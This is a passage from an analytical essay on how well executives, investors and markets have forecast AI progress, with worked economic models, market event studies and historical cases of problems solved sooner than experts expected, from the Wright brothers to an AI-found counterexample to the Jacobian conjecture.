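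Bold claims can also pay before anyone knows whether they are true. They may attract investors and customers, and researchers who want to work on something historic. Marcus thinks Musk makes his predictions to raise Tesla's share price, much of which depends on autonomous driving. Nobody can observe his motives, but a simple model shows what the incentive would do. Suppose an executive believes an event has probability q and publicly says p. He gains B × p from sounding confident, and loses C × (p − q)² in reputation for exaggerating. His best choice is

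p = q + B / (2C).

If an executive gains B times the probability he states and loses C times the squared error, he does best by overstating his belief by B / (2C), up to 100%. When B / (2C) is 0.3, an executive who believes 40% will say 70%, and one who believes 70% or more will say he is certain. The Brier score rewards honesty because it penalizes error without rewarding higher forecasts. Readers could subtract the exaggeration if they knew B and C, but these differ between executives and change when a company needs to raise money.

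Incentives do not explain every statement. On the weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He also called for mandatory safety rules that would limit OpenAI itself, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for how powerful the company's systems are.

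### How much inside knowledge helps

Insiders' early access to unreleased systems should improve their forecasts for the next few months much more than their forecasts for the next few years. In a forecast two years ahead, a wrong doubling time causes a much larger error than a starting point that is a few months old.

Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern best. He could see what programmers at Anthropic were doing with unreleased models, and Anthropic came much closer to his figure than Google or Microsoft did. His mistake was to speak as if the rest of the world would follow within months. The companies' claims of faster research also seem to count in their favour, since METR's investigation of Anthropic later supported those claims, though most of its evidence is not public.

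In other cases, inside knowledge did not appear to make forecasts more accurate. Musk had better data on Tesla's cars than any outsider, but he missed every deadline that has passed. Zuckerberg expected too much even though he could try the newest tools on thousands of employees, and Amodei expected too little despite having daily sales figures. Altman also seems to have underestimated the pace. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but now thought it might be.

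Company heads can't be compared fairly with outsiders, because hardly any outsiders forecast the same quantities at the same time. Marcus's forecast about AGI in 2025 was better than Musk's overconfident one, but that did not make him a good guide to what came next. In his review of that year, he wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns, only months after the date from which METR traces Anthropic's acceleration.

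Insiders often predict both that AI will improve very quickly and that it will transform the world. Hanania thinks they were clearly right about the first, but he asks where the growth and the job losses are. The performance of AI agents in 2025 supports his doubt about the second. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had forecast a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, judged that none of it had happened, and described an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. Newport made an exception for programming, which a few months later brought Anthropic far more customers than its chief executive had planned for.

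## Investors and markets: what prices and spending reveal

Investors lose money when their forecasts of AI are wrong, while executives often do not. But investors are betting on who will profit from AI, which depends only partly on how capable it becomes.

### From capability to price

In principle, a company's shares are worth the sum of its expected future profits, with later profits discounted because investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. For a company that sells AI,

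profit = value created for customers × share the company keeps − costs.

An investor can underestimate AI and still lose money. Suppose she expects a company's AI to create $100 billion of value a year, of which the company will keep 30%, at a cost of $20 billion, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If the AI creates twice as much value but competition cuts the company's share to 10%, revenue is only $20 billion and the profit she paid for disappears. An investor who wrongly expects AI to stall can also make money, for example by owning shares in a chip maker while its customers overspend.

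Interest rates also affect prices. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today at a rate of 5% and $51 at 7%. A rise from 5% to 7% therefore cuts its value by 17%, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### The $600 billion question

The best-known attempt to compare AI's costs with its revenue is Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, which David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm, wrote in June 2024. He started from a forecast that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would soon be selling them at a rate of $150 billion a year:

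required revenue = $150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion.

The first doubling covers the other costs of a data centre, such as energy, buildings and backup generators, which Cahn assumed would equal the cost of the chips. The second allows a 50% gross margin for the companies that use the chips to sell AI products. After he subtracted generous guesses at what large technology companies might earn from AI, about $500 billion of the required revenue was still missing. OpenAI, by far the largest seller, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

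Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, explains that the $600 billion is the revenue that one year's worth of equipment must bring in over its whole life. Comparing it with a single year's revenue, as people often do, is therefore misleading. If the equipment lasts five years, it must bring in $120 billion a year. The requirement reaches $600 billion a year only after companies have bought the same amount for five years running, so a large gap between that figure and annual revenue is normal early on. But Cahn warned that better chips would quickly make old ones less valuable. If the equipment lasts only three years, each year's purchases must bring in $200 billion a year.

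Cahn's figure has since grown to $1.5 trillion. He checks it by doubling the capital spending of the largest technology companies. The table applies the same doubling to figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

| Year | Cahn's figure | Spending by five companies | Twice that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
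| 2023 | $200bn | $150bn | $300bn |
| 2024 | $600bn | $226bn | $452bn |
| 2025 | $840bn | $381bn | $762bn |
| 2026 | $1,500bn | $755bn (forecast) | $1,510bn |

The two methods agree well only for the last two years, though Cahn calls them consistent. The early spending included a lot of warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, which have little to do with AI.

Revenue has grown faster than the requirement, but the gap between them in dollars has widened. OpenAI's revenue in June 2024 was 0.6% of Cahn's figure. In July 2026, Anthropic alone had a rumoured run rate of $60 billion, or 4% of the new figure. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion for OpenAI and about $4.8 billion for Anthropic, a combined annual rate of $42 billion.

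The result also depends on the assumed margin. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* assumes only that data centres must earn back what they cost. For American spending of $400 billion a year, it therefore requires $400 billion of lifetime revenue, whereas Cahn's second doubling would require $800 billion. It notes that Google and Meta already make $400 billion a year from advertising.

About a year after the first essay, Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. By July 2026, he thought AI coding had opened a clearer path to paying for the data centres. It is too early to know whether investors will recover their money, because most of the equipment is still new.

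In his essay, he called AI a potentially generation-defining technology and expected the harm to fall mainly on investors. He did not forecast that AI would stall. Nvidia's shareholders have since suffered some of that harm. The company was worth about $3.3 trillion when he wrote and roughly $3 trillion after its shares fell in November 2026, although its sales have since passed $100 billion in a single quarter. An investor who predicted the growth in sales perfectly and held the shares throughout would have made nothing.

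### Spending as a forecast

Wachter and Wachter draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same spending. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that companies judge their investments correctly and that the last dollar invested just breaks even. Under these assumptions, the spending planned up to 2027 makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030, and further booms could add as many as 58.

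Cahn asks whether the revenue will arrive, while Wachter and Wachter assume that it will and work out what must then be true of AI. Their answer depends on the companies having judged future demand well, but an executive who invests for fear of being left behind can spend as much as one who has good evidence of that demand. Jim Covello, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, doubted that such evidence existed. In July 2024 Willison (2024) quoted him as expecting over $1 trillion of spending within several years and asking what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He was right about the spending, which will pass that total at the five companies between 2024 and 2026 if they keep to their plans.

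### Market reactions to AI news

Economists measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They compare its movement around the news with the movement they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it moves with the market. The method works best when the news is sudden and nothing else important happens at the same time. The best-known market reactions to AI news fall well short of these conditions.

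| Event | Size of fall | Usual explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 27 January 2025 | Nvidia 17%, Nasdaq 3.1% | AI will need fewer chips | Delayed attention to old news; cheap AI could raise demand |
| Software sell-off, early February 2026 | S&P 500 nearly 1% | AI will replace software products | Indiscriminate selling |
| 5 November 2026 | Nasdaq 5.5%, chip fund 12% | Voters want limits on data centres | Debt, interest rates, a weak forecast from Qualcomm |
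| Week to 20 November 2026 | Nasdaq 10% | Doubt about who will profit from AI | Interest rates, regulation, turmoil at Nvidia |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, and put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at less than $6 million. Many investors concluded from this advance that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, about $590 billion, in a day. If Nvidia's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the Nasdaq's fall of about 3% would explain about 6 of those 17 percentage points and leave 11 for news about Nvidia.

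DeepSeek had published the cost a month earlier and R1 a week earlier, so the main change was that more investors had noticed. Cheaper AI can also raise spending on chips. If the cost of a task falls by 90% and people do eleven times as many tasks, they spend 10% more. The five companies increased their capital spending by 69% in 2025, so anyone who sold because they expected an early drop in demand for chips was wrong.

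In February 2026, share prices fell at companies whose products AI might replace. GlobalCapital described investors' worries about how long businesses from software to legal services could keep rivals out. Most commentators thought investors had overreacted, because prices fell throughout each sector even though companies with their own data stood to gain from AI. The fall in the S&P 500 was small enough to be ordinary noise. On February 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both released much better coding models, which AgFunderNews' *Navigating AI’s impact on public and private markets* calls a sea change. So much AI news came out within a few days that nobody can attribute the fall to one item.

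A large fall in software shares could have been rational. Suppose a software company is worth 20 times its yearly profit because investors demand a return five percentage points above the company's growth rate. If they now see an extra 1% chance each year that AI will destroy the business, its value drops from 20 times profit (1/0.05) to 16.7 times (1/0.06). The shares fall 17%, even though investors still think the company will probably survive the next few decades.

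GlobalCapital found it odd that this did not lift the large AI companies by as much, but the lost profits may go to customers through lower software prices rather than to another company.

The Nasdaq fell by 147 points, or less than 1%, on September 14, after the heads of AI companies had called for the industry to slow down, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). It is unclear what even this small drop shows about the pace investors expected, since the executives wanted to slow down because AI was advancing so fast.

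### The decline of November 2026

The largest fall came while AI systems were performing better than ever. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) attributed the November 5 losses to debt, interest rates, possible data centre delays and a weak forecast from the chip maker Qualcomm. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasised the midterm elections two days earlier, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) listed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the causes of the second fall. By November 20 the Nasdaq was a fifth below its October 6 peak.

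Some of these explanations can be tested. Nvidia's board soon reinstated Huang, but according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*, shares slid again after a day of optimism, so his departure can't have been the main cause. Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* rules out disappointing sales, since Nvidia had just beaten analysts' forecasts. It also casts doubt on the idea that investors were selling other shares to buy Anthropic's, which had started trading on November 19, because Anthropic's fell too.

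Its own explanation is that investors had begun to ask who would make money from AI. The economist Torsten Slok had pointed out in October that two sets of forecasts didn't fit together. Analysts expected the cash flow of companies that sell AI to double between 2025 and 2028, to about $2.4 trillion a year, but those who covered the companies that buy it expected only modest gains. Either the buyers would do much better than forecast, or the sellers would do worse. A third possibility is that businesses buy AI to keep up with competitors and pass the benefits on to consumers, in which case AI could be extremely capable without making its business users any richer.

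The same article reports that chip makers' shares cost almost 35 times their expected profits a little over a year earlier, and only ten times by late November. An analyst can turn such a ratio into a rough forecast. If a company pays out all its profits, which grow by g a year, and investors demand a return of r, then

price / next year's profit = 1 / (r − g).

If investors require a return (r) of 10%, a ratio of 35 implies growth of 7.1% a year forever, and a ratio of 10 implies no growth. But the ratio would also be 10 if investors still expected 7.1% growth but required a 17.1% return. The price alone doesn't show whether investors expect less growth or have become more fearful, and neither change would necessarily be about AI capability.

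On November 30, Cahn (2026) argued in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that shares were falling because investors had recognised that data centre spending was unsustainable, while AI's capabilities were "jumping upwards". He listed chip design, hardware engineering and battery research among the areas where AI had improved over the previous six months. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in the same weeks.

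The pattern of losses gives Cahn some support. Jared's *AI Bubble Update* reports an argument by James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal that if a bubble had burst, it was a small one, in chips and data centres. Semiconductor shares had doubled and then fallen by 43%, while companies with other sources of income, such as Amazon and Meta, had kept most of their value. If investors had lost faith in the technology itself, Anthropic should have been among the worst hit. It did fall below its initial price, but it had been trading for only a few days.

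Cahn's evidence for rising capability is weaker than his account of the market. Much of it is demonstrations and reports from start-ups, and he invests in start-ups for a living. He believes this work lets him see data six months to a year before the wider market does, but concedes he may be too early again.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

Share prices depend on which companies win. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for a price that does not, and proposed long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People save so that they will have more later. If they expect AI to make everyone rich, they have less need to save, and if they expect it to kill everyone, they have no reason to. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory,

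real interest rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

The effect would be visible long before the event. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that AI will raise growth, and with it short-term rates, by five points a year starting in ten years' time. A 30-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates expected over its life, so it should rise now by

5 × (20 / 30) × 0.2 ≈ 0.67 percentage points.

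Chow and colleagues found that across countries, higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real interest rates. If expectations of faster growth do raise rates, low rates imply that investors as a whole do not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

Risk complicates this inference. When the future is very uncertain, people buy safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down. With a common measure of risk aversion set at 3, the theoretical rate falls by 3σ², where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If AI raised expected growth by five points but also raised σ from almost nothing to 12%, the rate would rise by only 5 − 4.3 = 0.7 points. Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from their full model. They expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, yet the safe rate rises by only half a point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by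 three points. Modest interest rates are therefore compatible with a strong belief in AI, and higher rates would not prove such a belief, since governments and central banks also affect them.

Extinction is particularly hard to bet on, because a trader who expects it can profit from a rise in interest rates only if other traders come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money.

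### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tracked American bond yields around the releases of leading AI models to see how investors reacted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) summarises their result. Many people would have predicted that yields would rise, but the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, at a time when yields averaged about 4.25%. In a standard model, that would mean investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by three percentage points, or had come to expect slower growth. Over the same period, forecasters on Metaculus were predicting that AGI would arrive sooner than they had previously thought.

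Björkegren repeated the study with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. He included many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the earlier sample had left most of them out. He measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it.

| Releases | Number | Typical change in long-term yield |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 24 | −0.1 points |
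| Open-weight models | 23 | +0.1 points |
| All | 47 | About zero |

Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it is hard to see why one kind should make investors expect a richer or more dangerous future and the other a poorer or safer one. Investors may still think that the two will spread through the economy differently, or that different people will profit from them. Björkegren also found no clear link between the change in yields and a model's quality, its closeness to the frontier, or whether forecasters had moved their date for AGI. If yields responded to news about capability, at least one of these should have mattered.

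Another weakness is that the windows overlap. Each of the 47 windows covers 31 trading days, for a total of 1,457, but the whole period had only about 700, so the average day falls inside two windows. Björkegren used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it assumes that those effects are additive. Both studies also assume that companies choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves yields. The changes were smaller for inflation-protected bonds, whose yields are closest to the real rates in the theory. The pooled result provides no evidence that investors changed their view of AI's long-run effects in either direction, though they may have done so between releases.

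### Did venture investors assume a plateau?

Venture capitalists have to decide which kind of AI company will keep the profits. In July 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball accused many of them of assuming that AI would plateau early, and therefore expecting models to become commodities, interchangeable products that compete only on price. That expectation is reasonable if the assumption holds. If the leader stops improving, its rivals catch up and nobody needs to pay extra for its model. The profits would then go to companies that build applications, like those whose founders designed products around the current model.

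The reply is that AI models can become commodities even while they keep improving, as long as rivals stay close. William Blair's *The Next Big Question in AI Economics* argues that many of the most advanced models already perform alike and that prices are falling. Pueyo's *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, beat the leading American models on a coding test that summer, though it seemed a few months behind on other measures. Companies can copy a rival's model cheaply by training on its answers. If they keep doing so, customers may refuse to pay for the original, however good it becomes.

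Both sides can be partly right. Suppose that the value of all the tasks AI can do doubles every D months, and that the leader's rivals are L months behind. The leader is then alone in offering the tasks that became possible in the last L months, which make up a share of the total value equal to

1 − 2^(−L/D).

If value doubles every year and rivals are four months behind, the leader has 21% of the market to itself. If value doubles every six months, the same gap gives it 37%. If value doubles every year but rivals are only one month behind, the share is 6%, so models are nearly a commodity despite rapid progress. After a real plateau, the share falls to zero and models become fully a commodity as soon as rivals catch up.

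So far the leading AI companies have kept some pricing power. Anthropic expected revenue to rise from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the second, with its first operating profit. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) suggests that AI companies could also escape the "commodity trap" by moving from selling models to selling products that businesses find hard to leave.

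There is evidence against the claim that many investors believed in a plateau. Capobianco (2026), in *Is AI Becoming a Commodity?*, writes that investors had largely assumed the model makers and big cloud companies would capture the value. The investment advisers Campbell and Dallas (2026), in *AI Investing After the First Wave*, saw capabilities improving at "breakneck speed" that June. Cahn had predicted in 2024 that computing power would become a commodity even as AI transformed the economy. These writers are not a representative sample of venture capitalists, and Ball may have had others in mind.

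### Investors' own forecasts

Dated forecasts of capability from venture capitalists would settle the dispute, but the available polls cover markets instead. When Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, polled the audience at an AI conference in November 2026, 80% thought the industry was in a bubble that would probably deflate the next year or later. They were also almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale. The Nasdaq's first fall of that month came either just before the poll or days after it, so many AI shares fell sooner than the respondents had predicted.

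Individual forecasts have been no more accurate. In November 2025, Newcomer's *Markets Shudder Despite Nvidia's Bullish Outlook, Signaling Rising Risk* declared the long AI-driven rise in shares over, almost eleven months before the Nasdaq peaked. It correctly identified debt and Nvidia's investments in its own customers as risks, and similar worries arose the following autumn.

In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted delays to data centres and to AGI, along with faster adoption. Adoption did speed up, as Anthropic's sales show. His AGI prediction was consistent with the AI Futures Project's cautious dates of that winter, which its forecasters have since abandoned. The evidence on data centre delays is mixed. The five large companies planned to double their spending, but Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria* reports that lenders who had promised some $500 billion in August had not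 paid out any of it by mid-November.

The valuations of private start-ups adjust even more slowly. They held up in November while public shares fell, partly because venture funds raise money years in advance and can keep investing through a bad few months. One founder told Newcomer that markets have to fall for about nine months before the funds change their behaviour. A start-up's valuation may therefore reflect what investors believed about AI, and how much money they had, several model generations earlier.

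## Historical cases: technical problems solved sooner than expected

People who expect AI to solve some hard problem soon often point to earlier problems that were solved when experts thought a solution was decades away. Such a case helps a forecaster if the record shows what experts said just before the solution, how long people had already worked on the problem, what changed, and whether a trend line would have predicted the solution.

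### Flight, the chain reaction and the desert races

Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903 the physicist Samuel Langley launched a piloted aircraft that fell into the Potomac River, and the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wrights made their first powered flight in December 1903, ten weeks after Langley's launch.

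By the early 1900s, people had worked on heavier-than-air flight for about a century. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from earlier experimenters' figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. Their next glider flew well, and its pilot could steer it. After that, they mainly needed a light engine and good propellers.

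The newspaper judged the whole field by one crash, even though Langley's unmanned models had flown over half a mile in 1896. A chart of piloted powered flights would not have helped predict the Wrights' success, because the record distance was close to zero until the day they flew 852 feet. Charts of gliding distance or engine weight would have helped more.

Aircraft caused a huge jump in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the speed of planes was improving faster than that of ships, but planes could not compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, counts this as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, the group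 found only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress. Forecasters could have predicted the Atlantic jump by following the speed and range of aircraft, but not from records of Atlantic crossings alone.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon conceived of a chain reaction in which each neutron would release more neutrons, though he knew of no element that would sustain one. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium could be split, which supplied the element Szilard needed. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

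No trend line existed in 1933, but Fermi had an excellent one by 1942. If each neutron in a pile of uranium and graphite produces k new ones on average, each neutron that enters from outside leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and at k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Fermi's early test piles implied a k of about 0.87 for a very large pile, and purer materials raised it above 1 by the summer of 1942. He could then calculate roughly how many layers of bricks the final pile would need. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have in mind this sudden change from an inert pile to a highly reactive one. The jump in the power of explosives was a separate event.

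DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best entry covered a little over 7 miles of a 142-mile course, and Popular Science called the race a debacle. DARPA announced another race and doubled the prize to $2 million. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile course.

The result looks less miraculous after allowing for the all-or-nothing finish. If a vehicle breaks down at random every M miles on average, it finishes 132 miles with probability

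e^(−132/M).

The chance of finishing is 0.1% when M, the typical distance between failures, is 20 miles, 4% when it is 40, and 22%, the share of teams that finished, when it is 87. The teams' typical distance between failures must have risen at least tenfold in 19 months, although the two courses differed and the formula treats all vehicles as equally reliable. Robotics researchers had worked on driverless vehicles for decades, but nobody could draw a trend for this race from one result. The second race was also a poor guide to later progress, because the desert roads had no ordinary traffic, and companies spent the next two decades missing deadlines for driverless cars in cities.

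### Go and protein structure

Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed in 2014 that a computer would need about ten years to beat a top professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in March 2016, beating Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had expected to lose at most one game.

Go programs had improved steadily since 2006, when Coulom and others introduced a search method that tries many random continuations of a game. By 2014 they played as well as strong amateurs. Extending that trend would probably have given a date later than 2016 but earlier than Coulom's forecast. DeepMind then added neural networks to this kind of search, training them on human games and on games the program played against itself.

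DeepMind also used far more hardware than its rivals. The version that beat the European champion in 2015 ran on many machines at once and won 77% of its games against the same program on a single machine. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength, a program with a winning share of s is ahead by

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)),

or about 210 points here. Computing power therefore accounts for some of the surprise. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts' suggestion that someone should measure Go programs' Elo ratings "adjusted for hardware" to find out whether progress really jumped.

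Forecasters had much better data on progress in predicting protein structure. Biologists have known since about the 1960s that a protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its folded shape, but they could not reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, which uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest class of proteins, the best median score stayed at or below about 40 out of 100 for the decade to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

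In 2016 the trend gave little reason to expect a solution within four years, but by 2018 it gave much more. A forecaster who saw the first AlphaFold and expected another gain of about 20 points would have predicted a score of nearly 80 for 2020, which was less than 10 points too low. Many specialists were still astonished by the result. The biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime.

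DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures that other laboratories had measured over half a century, and its success depended on that work. It also brought a large, well-funded engineering team to a field of mostly small academic groups.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

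The correction explains little of the rise. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 5% score would have meant solving only about 9% of the remaining problems.

A trend line fitted in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, would have predicted the September result fairly closely. The record had risen by 2.1 units in six months on the scale ln(s / (1 − s)), which allows for the S-shaped path of test scores. Another eight months at that pace gives 89% for September. Forecasters could not have fitted a trend to Tier 4 itself in July 2025, because there was only one result.

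Testing a model repeatedly on the same problem gives forecasters earlier warning of a new capability than a single score does. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician who had thought of AI as just a "very advanced calculator", contributed a problem related to work he had pursued for nearly twenty years. According to The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician*, GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in 11 usually fails a single attempt, but has a 65% chance of at least one success in 11 attempts and a 91% chance in 25. A forecaster who knows which problems a model solves occasionally has a good idea of which ones the next model will solve regularly.

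### An 87-year-old conjecture

In late 2026 the podcast 80,000 Hours cited the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematics problem that had stood for 87 years until AI helped to settle it. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in its general form in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

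Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on July 19, 2026, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. In the form given by Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, with u = 1 + xy, it turns the three numbers (x, y, z) into

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with school algebra, so Alpöge's employer is irrelevant to whether the result is true. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which builds on the result to refute a related conjecture, also reports an independent check in exact arithmetic. The two-dimensional case remains open.

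The counterexample is much harder to find than to check. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, whereas three polynomials of this kind have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each), so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

Experts had tried for decades to prove the Jacobian conjecture. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* names two eminent mathematicians whose proofs contained subtle errors. It also quotes a 2017 comment that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample, which turned out to be close to the truth. Within four days of the counterexample AI helped find, other mathematicians had found infinitely many more and a geometric explanation, according to Gao (2026) in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Van den Essen (2026),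 who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how someone could have found one without AI, using only very elementary mathematics.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly the same distance apart, and guessed that an arrangement much like a square grid was about the best possible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a better one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, told The Indian Express (*AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*) that he had expected a solution to be a long way off and that, like most people, he had expected a proof of Erdős's guess. Forecasters could not have predicted the date from a trend line, because partial progress on a conjecture can't be scored. The best warning was a similar result two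 months earlier. In both cases, mathematicians had mostly tried to prove a statement that was false.

Bloom's caution was reasonable because he had seen false alarms. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. Checking can also take time. On November 28, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* that mathematicians were still checking whether AI had solved another old problem.

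### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Famous cases can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts tried to study them more systematically in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in 2020. For each new record in a technology, the researchers estimated how far ahead of schedule it came:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / past yearly progress − years since the old record.

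They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if they judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, make a simple example. They work only when very cold, and physicists had raised the highest working temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. Many thought that theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another that worked at about 93. The second jump is therefore

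(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years,

which agrees with the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The same page puts progress after the discovery at 5.7 kelvin a year. Measured against that faster rate, the gain of 58 kelvin is worth only about ten years, so the jump looks enormous mainly because earlier progress had been so slow.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile, produced those 14 jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump.

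The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, counts as a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram, or over 3,000 with other assumptions about the earlier trend. But early nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 including development, compared with roughly $10,500 for TNT.

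The choice of curve matters as much. The Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of British warships fits a curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Epoch AI faced the same difficulty when it compared curves for AI progress.

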